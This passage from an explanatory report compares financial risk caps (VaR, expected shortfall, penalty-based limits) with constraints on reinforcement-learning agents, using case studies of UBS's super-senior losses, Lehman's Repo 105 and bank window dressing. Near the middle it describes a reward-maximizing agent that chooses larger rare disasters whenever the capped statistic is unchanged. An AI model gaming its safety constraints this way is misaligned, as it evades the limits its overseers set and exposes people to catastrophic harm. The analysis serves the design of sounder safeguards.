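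When markets have fallen and the floor is in doubt, the cap may also lead the investor to hold more stock than an investor with no cap would, in the hope of finishing above the floor. In a model of the whole market, Basak and Shapiro find that such investors make stock prices more volatile in downturns.

As an alternative, Basak and Shapiro cap the expected loss below the floor, valued at market prices:

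E[ξ (F − W)⁺] ≤ ε

Here (F − W)⁺ is the shortfall below the floor, or zero if there is none, and ξ is a state's claim price divided by its probability. In the three-state example, a cap of $1 allows a shortfall of $33.3 in the worst state, since 0.03 × 33.3 = 1. The investor ends up with $56.7 there, more than with no cap. In the full model, this investor also has smaller losses in the worst states than an investor with no cap, and never holds a larger share of stock.

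Basak and Shapiro report that expected losses in the worst states may be two to ten times larger under a VaR cap than under an expected-loss cap. The ratio depends heavily on the tightness of the loss cap. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a 95% VaR, the ratio is 3.4 with a loss cap of 0.5% of initial wealth and 1.3 with a cap of 2%. In the same set of calculations, the VaR cap increased these losses by only 1% to 10% compared with no cap. For a cautious investor, then, a VaR cap fails mainly because it does almost nothing to limit the worst losses.

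Later work found that the result is weaker under some conditions. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to the model, the investor moved closer to insuring every state. Researchers disagree about what happens when a bank recalculates VaR repeatedly, as banks do in practice. Basak and Shapiro say the investor's strategy keeps the same structure, but Cuoco, He and Issaenko (2008) found that VaR caps work better when traders must update them with new information.

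### A trader with limited losses under an ES cap

Bank regulators later replaced VaR with ES, which accounts for the size of tail losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, show that an ES cap can still fail if the trader does not bear the full loss. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses at most a job and a reputation. The shareholders of a limited company don't bear the full loss either.

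Armstrong and Brigo model such people with an S-shaped utility function. It is concave for gains, like a cautious investor's, but for large losses each further dollar lost reduces utility by less. They prove that in many standard market models, an ES cap does not lower the best expected utility this trader can reach.

The proof uses a position that earns a moderate amount almost always and loses a huge amount very rarely. Suppose that a trader sells a contract that pays $1,000 with probability 0.01%, and receives $10 for it. The contract can cost the seller $990, but the worst 1% of outcomes consists mostly of cases where nothing happens and the trader keeps the $10. The 99% ES is

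0.01 × 990 − 0.99 × 10 = 0

The trader can therefore sell a million contracts without using any of the ES budget. That position earns $10 million with probability 99.99% and otherwise loses $990 million. A trader who can lose no more than their job has an incentive to make the position larger, while the bank's possible loss grows without limit.

Suppose a contract pays $1 with probability q. Selling it at price Q has an ES of q/p − Q, where p is the tail probability. For a 99% ES, p is 0.01, so the measured risk is zero or less if the price is at least 100 times the expected payout. At that price, selling a few contracts would be an excellent bet for the bank too, but the ES cap fails because it does not limit how many the trader sells.

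The theorem therefore needs strong assumptions. The market must be complete, the trader must be able to trade any amount without moving prices, and claims that pay out only in certain rare states must cost an arbitrarily large multiple of those states' probability. The Black–Scholes model, the textbook model of option prices, meets the last condition whenever a stock's expected return is higher than the interest rate. But these states can be extremely unlikely. If the stock's expected excess return over a year is 0.4 times its volatility, claims cost 100 times their probability only for outcomes more than 11 standard deviations below the mean, and nobody insures such outcomes. Armstrong and Brigo concede that complete markets are an idealization and expect the theorem's "infinitely bad" outcomes to be merely very bad in practice.

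Armstrong and Brigo (2019) drop the assumption of complete markets in their follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*. They consider the worst case for a risk manager, a trader who values every dollar of gain equally and does not mind losses. They prove that a cap based on a coherent risk measure fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market offers a position with zero or negative cost, zero or negative measured risk, and some chance of a gain. Coherent risk measures are positively homogeneous, meaning that measured risk scales in proportion to the size of a position, so the trader can enlarge such a position without its measured risk ever rising above zero.

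Whether real markets offer such positions depends on the probabilities the risk manager assumes. If all returns follow a bell curve, a trader could defeat a 99% ES cap only with a position whose expected excess return is at least 2.665 times its volatility, which is unrealistic over a year or less. Armstrong and Brigo also examined options on the S&P 500, an index of large U.S. stocks, and found that ES caps failed even at very small tail probabilities under some plausible models with more frequent extreme moves. One of these models was based on past price movements and another on option prices. These results assume the trader can buy and sell unlimited amounts at quoted prices.

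They also assume that the trader faces the cap once, for a fixed period. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) argues that the situation is very different when the cap applies continuously as the trader's position changes.

### Penalizing large losses more than proportionally

Armstrong and Brigo's own remedy is to cap a penalty that grows faster than the loss. The risk manager chooses an exponent γ above 1 and requires

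E[(loss)^γ] ≤ a fixed limit

where gains count as a loss of zero. With γ = 2, selling one of the $1,000 contracts has an expected penalty of 0.0001 × 990², or about 98. Selling ten has a penalty of about 9,800, because ten times the loss has a hundred times the penalty. A limit of 10,000 would therefore stop the trader at ten contracts, while the 99% ES would be zero for any number.

The cap works here because the trader can't use the $10 gains to offset the rare loss, and because the penalty rises faster than the position. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a market with finitely many assets and fixed prices, this kind of cap fails only if traders can make a profit with no possibility of loss. The theorem holds for any exponent above 1. But the cap makes accurate probabilities more important, because an event with a probability of 0.01% can account for most of the penalty.

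### Why the two verdicts differ

Basak and Shapiro recommend capping a kind of average loss, while Armstrong and Brigo reject ES, partly because they model different people. Basak and Shapiro's investor suffers more from each further dollar of loss and so avoids extreme losses even where the cap permits them, whereas Armstrong and Brigo's trader is not reluctant to risk them.

ES averages gains and losses within the tail and weights them by probability, whereas Basak and Shapiro's cap counts only shortfalls below the floor and weights them by market price. If a trader already at the floor sells a contract for $10 that pays out $1,000 in a disaster, the sale uses $10 of the cap. A $1 million cap therefore lets the trader raise at most $1 million by selling such contracts, however little the trader minds losses.

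Basak and Shapiro say that weighting shortfalls by probability instead of price would make little difference to their investor, but it would make a large difference to a trader with limited losses. The same contract would then use only its expected payout, about 10 cents, of the cap, so a cap of $1 million would allow about $100 million of premiums.

A reward-maximizing agent in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has preferences more like those of Armstrong and Brigo's trader. Its reward excludes the cost, so the cost affects its choices only through the cap. The agent will choose a larger disaster if doing so brings slightly more reward and leaves the capped statistic unchanged. Basak and Shapiro found that a VaR cap makes the worst losses only slightly larger, but that result depends on the investor's own caution, so it is no reason to expect a similarly small increase with this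 agent.

Unlike trading losses, the agent's costs often can't be negative. There can't be fewer than zero collisions or speeding steps, so an agent can't offset a rare disaster with gains elsewhere in the tail. A 99% ES cap of 25 then keeps the chance of a cost of 1,000 at or below 0.025%, whatever the agent's preferences. That protection disappears if a developer defines cost as harm minus benefit, because benefits in most episodes could then offset a catastrophe in a few.

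### Capping the tail in reinforcement learning

An agent in training has to estimate its tail risk from a limited number of episodes. If the cap allows 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit, a batch of 100 contains only about two episodes from the tail, so the estimate is very noisy.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean and variance of all the episodes instead. Their method, called Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost for any distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. An agent meets a VaR cap with cost limit ℓ and violation probability ε if

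μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ε = 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This requirement is stricter than an ES cap, which is stricter than a VaR cap. It also limits the size of rare costs, because the variance depends on their squares. With ε = 1% and a limit of 25, a cost with a probability of 0.01% can be at most about 250, compared with 2,500 under the corresponding ES cap.

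Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a running robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a navigation task with hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). They allowed 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit and trained each method 30 times. The table compares Canary with two related methods, one that estimates the VaR cap directly by counting violations and one that caps ES. A run counts as safe if its average violation rate over the second half of training was at most 2%.

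| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | VaR by counting | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | ES | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | VaR by counting | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | ES | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | VaR by counting | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | ES | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
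| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

On every task, Canary was at least as reliable as the other two methods but earned the lowest reward. An algorithm with no cap earned a reward of 1,321 on EcoAnt and exceeded the cost limit in 69% of episodes.

The ES results also show that a stricter statistic does not guarantee a safer agent. Any policy that meets the ES cap must also meet the VaR cap, yet the ES method broke the VaR cap in every EcoAnt run. Canary fell short of its own condition on EcoAnt and PointGoal, where its typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of 7. It met the VaR cap in most runs only because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative.

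A developer who assumed a bell curve would have badly underestimated how often these agents commit violations. On EcoAnt, where the margin was 6.1 standard deviations, a bell curve predicts a violation rate of about one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, where the margin was 5.0 standard deviations, it predicts about one in ten million, and the actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

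*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) caps ES itself. The method trains a neural network to predict the whole distribution of future costs and penalizes the agent for the average of that distribution's upper tail. The size of the penalty, λ, rises when the ES of recent real episodes is above the budget, so an optimistic prediction cannot keep λ low. But the agent still learns from predicted costs, so the method shares the weakness that Shmueli and Shperberg demonstrated with their one-step problem.

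Tail predictions are also more sensitive to error than average predictions. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in ES is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the typical error in the predicted quantiles and ε is the tail share. For the worst 1% of outcomes, the error could be up to ten times δ.

Their method kept the average cost per episode within a budget of 25 on all ten simulated robot tasks, and had the lowest or joint-lowest cost on seven. On four, it also had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within budget. But average costs do not directly show how bad the worst episodes were. In a separate comparison, Keswani and colleagues varied the tail share from 100%, which is the ordinary average, down to 20%. Smaller shares led to lower average costs with similar rewards, while the agent using the ordinary average often had costs near or above the budget. Even the 20% tail is far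 broader than the 1% tail of a 99% ES.

They also tested the method in a driving simulator with random traffic, where each collision or departure from the road counted as 1 against a budget of 0.1 per episode. Their method averaged a lower total than the alternatives, but every method, including theirs, ended over budget.

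## Positions that the measure scores as almost riskless: UBS in 2007

UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, wrote down its U.S. mortgage securities and related holdings by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Roughly half, $21.7 billion, came from one kind of security, the super senior tranche, of which the bank held about $50 billion. These figures come from *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an investigation by UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. A better statistic would probably not have prevented the losses. Expected shortfall (ES) would also have been small, because UBS would have computed it from the same price history as its value at risk (VaR), and that history contained no mortgage crash.

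### How a super senior tranche works

Bonds backed by a pool of home loans come in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses first, and a higher tranche loses nothing until the ones below it are gone. To create a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a bank repeats the process by buying tranches from many different mortgage pools, combining them into a new pool and dividing that pool into tranches too. The top one, called the super senior tranche, ranks above even the CDO's other tranches rated AAA, the highest rating.

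In an invented example, a CDO holds $1 billion of mortgage bonds and has a super senior tranche of $600 million, so the lower tranches absorb the first $400 million of losses. Each bond is a thin slice of its own pool of mortgages. It loses nothing until losses on that pool reach 10%, and it is worthless once they reach 13%.

If a local housing slump wipes out 30% of the bonds, the lower tranches absorb the whole loss and the super senior tranche is untouched. A national slump that hits every mortgage pool equally has a very different effect:

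| Losses on the mortgages | Losses on the bonds in the CDO | Losses on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 33% | 0% |
| 12% | 67% | 44% |
| 13% | 100% | 100% |

The tranche goes from no loss to total loss as mortgage losses rise from 11.2% to 13%. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission says this is why an AAA rating on a super senior tranche does not mean the same as an AAA rating on corporate or government bonds. In a falling market, the tranches underneath can disappear quickly, and the rating agencies had not allowed for this in their ratings.

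### A VaR of almost nothing

UBS calculated VaR by historical simulation, using market moves from the past five years. It used a ten-day horizon and 99% confidence for internal limits and capital. In April 2008 the bank published a report to shareholders on its losses. A news summary of that report, *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, describes those five years as a time of "relatively positive growth". The bank's risk staff also gave too much weight to the AAA rating, and the risk numbers reflected this.

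UBS also hedged many of the tranches and came to regard them as "VaR neutral", meaning that holding more of them did not raise VaR. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the tranches then dropped out of the key internal risk reports. They also required very little regulatory capital, so neither the VaR limit nor the capital requirement gave the traders much reason to stop buying.

In its annual report for 2007, UBS put the average ten-day VaR of the whole bank at CHF 535 million. A fall of about 1% in the value of the super seniors alone would have cost that much, and the eventual write-downs equaled about 43% of the holding. Because the write-downs built up over roughly a year, a fairer comparison converts the ten-day VaR to a one-year figure. The usual rule multiplies it by about five, which gives only CHF 2.7 billion for all the bank's trading positions combined.

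The measured risk rose only after the losses had begun. At the end of 2007, the mortgage positions that UBS planned to remove from VaR were adding about CHF 260 million to its investment bank's total VaR. The bank then updated its price history to include more of November and December's turmoil, which would have more than tripled that contribution. From the first quarter of 2008, it left these positions out of VaR, saying that a ten-day VaR was not an adequate measure for assets with no liquid market.

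### Cheap funding and a very large position

Because investors considered super seniors almost risk-free, the tranches paid very little interest and were hard to sell to outsiders. But they paid more than UBS charged its investment bank for funding, so the investment bank could hold them and keep the difference, a strategy called a carry trade. At a margin of 0.2 percentage points, for example, a $100 million holding would earn only $200,000 a year, while $50 billion would earn $100 million. The trade made sense only in very large amounts, but its profit per unit of measured risk was high because its VaR was close to zero.

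The margin depended on how UBS financed its own businesses. Until the summer of 2007, the bank funded every business line on the same terms, which were generous by competitors' standards because UBS had an AA+ credit rating and could borrow cheaply. A desk paid nothing extra for assets that might be hard to sell, and it did not have to match the length of its borrowing to the life of its assets. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission reports that UBS could leave its funding price "neutral" because people at the bank generally believed that its risk controls were sensitive enough. Because UBS trusted VaR and its other controls, it did not set a funding charge that might have caught the risks VaR missed.

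UBS's super-senior position grew from nothing in February 2006 to $50 billion in September 2007, as The Sunday Telegraph (2008) reported from the bank's shareholder report. Some of it came from UBS's business of creating CDOs. Toward the end of the mortgage boom, banks could keep creating CDOs only by holding the top slices that nobody else wanted. But UBS bought $20.8 billion of its super seniors from third parties, according to a passage from the shareholder report that Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. UBS did not need those purchases to complete its own deals, so the carry trade explains them better.

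### Protection on the first few percent

UBS hedged super seniors in two ways. In what it called negative basis trades, it insured individual tranches with monoline insurers, companies that specialize in guaranteeing bonds. UBS relied mainly on its own ratings of these insurers and did not take into account that an insurer was more likely to fail if the CDOs it had guaranteed lost value, which is when UBS would need the insurance.

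The other kind of hedge, called AMPS, covered only the first losses on a position, typically 2% to 4% of its face value. The desk still considered these positions fully hedged. According to the shareholder report that Salmon quotes, statistical analyses of past price movements had indicated that this much protection would cover any loss. On a $100 million holding with 3% protection, a 43% write-down costs $43 million, of which the hedge pays back $3 million. By the end of 2007, AMPS positions accounted for about 63% of the losses on super seniors.

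Because VaR and the hedge both relied on past prices, the hedge was not an independent check on VaR. A misleading price history made VaR too low and the hedge too small.

UBS's internal reports made the problem worse by counting a position with a 3% hedge as fully hedged. Senior managers saw subprime positions only after hedges had been subtracted, a practice called netting, and positions that counted as hedged did not appear at all. A $10 billion holding with $300 million of protection would show up as zero instead of $9.7 billion. In August 2007, UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would gain from a rise in the U.S. mortgage market and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain from a fall. Before the crisis, its senior managers had no concise overview of the subprime total.

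Netting also made the purchases look prudent. While UBS was collecting bonds for a new CDO, it left them unhedged. After packaging them, it kept the super senior tranche and bought a hedge. The managers responsible believed this improved the bank's risk position, although UBS still held the tranche that would later cause its largest losses.

### The missing cap on notional

A cap on notional, or face value, does not depend on a price history or a credit rating, so it would have limited the position even though the model was wrong. With a cap of $10 billion, a 43% write-down would have cost $4.3 billion. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that most of the business lines had no such cap.

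UBS had several opportunities to introduce such a limit. Its senior managers were discussing limits on the growth of the bank's total assets as early as 2005. In March 2007 a group risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being, and UBS did not adopt them until the middle of that year. The bank also approved AMPS trades one at a time, and only after acquiring the tranches they were meant to protect. The Commission thought that UBS should have put so many trades through its approval process for new businesses, which might have led to a ceiling on their face value.

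A $10 billion notional cap treats government bonds and subprime CDOs alike, so a desk with no other limit has an incentive to fill it with the riskiest assets available. The cap works better alongside a VaR limit, which constrains risky positions even when their notional is small, while the cap constrains positions whose VaR is deceptively low.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission did not object to the lack of balance-sheet limits, which it called a legitimate business judgment. But it concluded that UBS had not correctly assessed or adequately limited the risks of its super seniors and other mortgage holdings, and that this violated Swiss banking law's requirement of proper business conduct. UBS later expanded its use of what it calls operational limits, which can be caps on notional amounts.

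### Whether anyone knew

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn a higher bonus. It also found no evidence that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. It concluded that the people who built the positions trusted the bank's risk management and thought UBS was well protected.

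Their behavior in 2007 supports this. UBS kept adding super seniors in the second quarter, after the first signs of trouble in subprime mortgages, and internal reports to senior management remained optimistic until the middle of the year. The managers of the fixed income business were even considering a request for higher risk limits so they could hold more. If they had known that the position was far more dangerous than it looked, they would have had good reason to avoid the scrutiny such a request might bring. This evidence is not conclusive. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's pay system rewarded short-term profits, so a trader might have wanted higher limits even while doubting the risk numbers.

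The Commission made its own inquiries and spoke to many of the people involved, but it built on an investigation by UBS that was not meant to establish any individual manager's responsibility. UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the resulting report with help from outside advisers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. An investigation of this kind is better for finding weak procedures than for finding out what a particular trader believed.

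The Sunday Telegraph gives a less innocent account. In 2002, UBS's risk managers studied about $25 billion of U.S. mortgage positions and warned that selling them could take six months to a year. A stress test of a 20% to 30% fall in U.S. property prices then showed losses of only $500 million, or 2% of the holdings. The risk managers could not understand why the figure was so low. When they recommended that the positions not grow further, the bank's top risk officer suggested that they look for other jobs. In 2004, UBS changed its VaR model for mortgage securities, which lowered VaR.

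This shows that some people at UBS had reason to doubt the numbers years earlier. But a spokesman for the bank replied that the loss-making investments were based on mortgages issued in 2006 and 2007 and did not date from 2002. The newspaper's evidence suggests that senior staff did not want to hear criticism of a profitable business, but it does not show that the CDO traders knew their super seniors were dangerous.

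UBS could have built up these positions without anyone knowing they were dangerous. Its board set the investment bank ambitious profit targets while keeping its appetite for risk low, and the bank repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and for certain loans to heavily indebted companies. Managers under those constraints will look for trades that add profit without adding measured risk. The super seniors were such trades, and everyone involved could approve them in good faith because the risk reports showed little or no risk.

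Another part of UBS had made a similar switch earlier. The unit that managed the bank's reserve of easily sold assets held a large amount of Japanese government bonds. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the shareholder report's explanation that UBS's credit controllers lowered their rating for Japan, so the unit had to cut this holding. In late 2002 or early 2003, the unit started a portfolio of asset-backed securities. By June 2007 it had followed the bank's own measure of safety into $30 billion of these securities, and UBS later wrote down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

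### A mistake that many banks made

UBS may have misjudged subprime risk rather than exploited a measure. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission says that virtually every other market participant made the same errors about this risk, and that supervisors also failed to recognize the danger in time. UBS's own research analysts published a good deal of evidence of trouble in the subprime market, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. UBS says that neither its traders nor its risk controllers foresaw the extreme rates of default. If everyone believed that super seniors were safe, VaR merely reflected that belief, and a bank with no VaR limit might have bought them too.

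This explains why the measure was wrong, but not why UBS's losses were so large. They were far higher than those of most competitors, some of which had begun reducing their exposure to U.S. housing in the third quarter of 2006. The banks' VaR exceptions, days on which the loss exceeded the VaR reported beforehand, also differed widely. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* compared them for the third quarter of 2007:

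| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions expected in a quarter | Exceptions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | Less than 1 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | Less than 1 | 7 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | About 3 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | About 3 | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | About 3 | 3 |

Every bank in the table went through the same market turmoil, but UBS had more than twice as many exceptions as Credit Suisse at the same confidence level. Over the whole of 2007, UBS had 29 exceptions, when two or three would be normal. Before that, it had had none since 1998, so the exception count gave no warning while the bank was building its position.

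UBS accumulated super seniors, the CDO tranches with the lowest yields and almost no measured risk. This is some evidence that risk limits influenced what it bought, because a bank that was simply confident about U.S. housing could have earned more from the lower tranches of the same CDOs. But a bank that sincerely wanted safe assets might also have chosen the super seniors. Both explanations could be true, since a widely shared mistake can make a measure wrong while targets, cheap funding and missing caps determine how much of the mismeasured asset a particular bank buys.

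### Risks not in VaR

Supervisors now call the risks that a bank's model omits or captures badly *risks not in VaR* (RNIV). The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market Risk* (2017), a statement of what the British supervisor expects from banks, requires a bank to identify and measure these risks at least once a quarter for its approved models. One example is basis risk, the risk that two prices which normally move together will diverge. Another is the risk of an event that could harm the business but does not appear in the price history.

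If there is enough data, the bank calculates a VaR for each missing risk and a stressed VaR based on data from a past crisis, and holds capital against both. Otherwise it runs a stress test and holds capital at least equal to the resulting loss. It may not assume that gains on one of these risks will offset losses on another.

In 2007, UBS's measure missed the risk that super seniors could fall sharply while other AAA bonds did not. Suppose the bank had tested a 10% fall. With protection covering the first 3%, it would have lost 7% of its $50 billion position, or $3.5 billion, and would have needed that much additional capital. At the invented margin of 0.2 percentage points, the position earned $100 million a year, less than 3% of that capital. Even this test, which is far milder than what happened, would have made the trade look much less attractive.

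This remedy works only if someone thinks of the risk and chooses a severe enough test. UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its risk models and discarded them as unrealistic. But before the crisis, its internal auditors analyzed losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit inside UBS, and told a group risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for an in-depth study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. With a compulsory quarterly list, that observation might have led to a capital charge sooner. The Prudential Regulation Authority can also require a bank to add missing risks to its list.

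In December 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published rules that replace this category with "risks not in model", because they use ES instead of VaR. Under its *Internal model approach* (2023), a charge for these risks is one of four parts of a bank's capital requirement for market risk, along with charges for ES, defaults and risk factors that the bank cannot model.

Swiss supervisors have used a similar remedy on UBS itself. *Finma hits UBS with $7bn add-ons* reports that the Commission's successor, Finma, added $5.5 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) to account for time decay, the change in a position's value as time passes. At a required capital ratio of 8%, the bank needed about $440 million more capital.

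## Limits met on reporting dates and during calm markets

Timing can make a bank's measured exposure lower than its true exposure in two ways. A bank that knows the reporting date can shrink its positions for that date and rebuild them afterward. And because value at risk (VaR) relies on recent data, a calm year lowers VaR and lets the bank hold a larger position under the same limit.

### Repo 105 at Lehman Brothers

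The U.S. investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. In the year before, investors had pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. Many of the assets Lehman wanted to sell, such as real estate positions, would have fetched far less than its own valuations. So it relied increasingly on a transaction called Repo 105 to make its balance sheet look smaller at the end of each quarter. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reconstructs how this worked.

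In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon after. This is a loan with collateral, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it owes appears as debt. Lenders typically wanted about $102 of safe securities for every $100 of cash. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 and used the larger margin to justify recording a sale instead of a loan. It could not find a U.S. law firm to support this treatment, so it ran the trades through its London subsidiary under an English legal opinion.

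As an invented example, take a firm with $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity:

| Step | Assets | Debt | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $350 billion | $325 billion | 14 |
| Hand over $52.5 billion of securities for $50 billion of cash | $350 billion | $325 billion | 14 |
| Use the cash to repay other debts | $300 billion | $275 billion | 12 |
| After the quarter ends, borrow $50 billion and buy the securities back | $350 billion | $325 billion | 14 |

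The sale alone doesn't change leverage, because the firm receives cash and a $2.5 billion claim under the buyback agreement in place of the securities. Leverage falls when the firm repays other debts. With an ordinary repo, assets and debt would both rise by $50 billion in the second step and fall back in the third, so leverage would still be 14.

Lehman's trades usually lasted seven to ten days. It kept the income from the securities and had to buy them back, so it gave up little of their risk. Valukas compared the net leverage that Lehman reported, which leaves out some low-risk assets, with what it would have been without the trades:

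| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its papers, Lehman's auditor described a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material. But Lehman's leverage did fall over these six months, by 4.0 as reported and by 3.9 without the trades. Repo 105 therefore hid how high the leverage was, but did little to hide its direction.

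The daily balances rose at the end of the quarter and then fell. Lehman had $31 billion in these trades on February 22, 2008, $49.1 billion a week later on the last day of the quarter, and $12.75 billion two weeks after that. The trades cost more than ordinary repos, which Lehman could have done with the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Some former staff said that the trades provided financing, but a need for cash does not explain why Lehman chose the more expensive way to get it. The day before the February quarter ended, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions and wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

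Lehman had internal rules against such spikes. One limited the month-end balance to 120% of the daily average, and Lehman broke it at every quarter-end after the first quarter of 2006. Lehman also exceeded its $25 billion cap on the trades by about $25 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2008. Valukas concluded that a court could find Lehman's financial statements materially misleading, but he did not decide whether Lehman had followed accounting rules for the trades.

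### Window dressing at large banks

Window dressing is a temporary cut in a bank's positions before a reporting date. Large banks must keep the ratio of their capital to their total exposures above a minimum, and some jurisdictions calculate this ratio from quarter-end figures. A bank can raise the ratio by ending some of its repo lending and using the cash to repay its own repo borrowing. American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* warned that some banks might meet the minimum only four times a year. Unlike Lehman, a bank that closes its repos actually has a smaller balance sheet on the reporting date.

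The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, documented the pattern in its 2018 annual report. An extract published by the research firm Finadium shows that major euro area banks' year-end cuts in repos grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after banks began disclosing their leverage ratios in 2015.

Some of these cuts may happen because companies borrow less at the end of a quarter to tidy up their own accounts, or because markets slow down over the holidays, rather than because of the banks' own limits. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022 to isolate the effect of one rule, which requires extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators, many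 of which they measure only at year-end. The extra capital requirement rises from 1% of risk-weighted assets (RWA) at a score of 229 to 1.5% at 230.

Suppose a bank has a score of 235 and holds 8% of the world's privately traded derivatives by notional value. These derivatives have a weight of 6.67% in the score, so they contribute about 53 points. Cutting them by a fifth at year-end would lower the score to about 224. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would then need $5 billion less capital.

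Banks just below a threshold have the most to gain from such a cut, since a little growth would push them over. Naylor and colleagues compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold with 55 that were not. They measured how far each bank's derivatives at year-end fell below the average of the quarters before and after. Until the capital requirement took effect in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. In 2019, the banks just below a threshold cut theirs by more than 20%, while the other banks' cuts had hardly changed.

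After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, the researchers attribute 8 percentage points of the cuts to the rule. That is about €30 trillion of notional each year, or roughly half of the total year-end fall. Notional is a face value, so actual risk fell by far less. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in 2020 and 2021, and the evidence for repos was weaker than for derivatives.

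Even so, temporary cuts can change how much capital a bank must hold. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that window dressing lowered the requirements of up to 13 European Union banks between 2014 and 2020, including three that avoided being classified as G-SIBs. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a later study by Pliszka and Schlam from Germany's central bank, covers large international banks over eight years. It found that G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as strongly as other banks at year-end and rebuilt them about twice as strongly early in the next year.

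### Averaging over the reporting period

The obvious remedy is to measure positions every day and use the average. If the firm in the Repo 105 example removes $50 billion of assets for 7 days of a 90-day quarter, its average assets are $346 billion and its reported leverage is about 13.8 instead of 12. To report 12, it would have to keep the assets off its balance sheet for the whole quarter.

The Bank for International Settlements found that repos swung less at U.S. and British banks, which report averages, than at euro area and Swiss banks, which report quarter-end figures. The two groups differ in other ways too. But Naylor and colleagues found that U.S. banks' derivatives fell sharply at year-end, when they count toward the G-SIB score, which suggests that U.S. banks are not simply less inclined to window-dress.

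Regulators have adopted averaging only in part. Since 2019, the Basel Committee has asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside their quarter-end figures. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that in 2024 the Committee consulted on also averaging the G-SIB indicators, and that it preferred daily values. The industry associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that daily or monthly averages would be a significant operational burden and that there was little real evidence of window dressing. Their claim about the evidence is hard to reconcile with the results of Naylor and colleagues.

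The associations proposed using quarter-end values instead. A 20% cut at year-end alone would then lower the annual average by only 5%, but a bank could still lower it by the full 20% by repeating the cut at every quarter-end. European banks already cut their repos every quarter.

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* proposed averaging some indicators of U.S. G-SIBs over the year. PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks* reports that the averages would use daily or monthly values. The proposal would also shrink the steps between capital surcharges, so a bank would gain less by staying just below a threshold.

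Even a limit based on daily averages allows dangerous peaks. A firm could average $350 billion in assets over a 90-day quarter by holding $700 billion for 9 days and about $311 billion on the other 81. A cap on an AI agent's expected cost allows similar peaks.

Averaging also can't correct an error that is present every day. Lehman usually had between $15 billion and $30 billion in Repo 105 trades even mid-quarter, and a daily average would have missed those assets too. Another of its internal rules called for keeping the Repo 105 balance at about 80% of the month-end amount throughout the month. If Lehman had followed that rule with a month-end balance of $50 billion, about $40 billion would have been missing from its balance sheet every day.

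### A calm year under a fixed VaR limit

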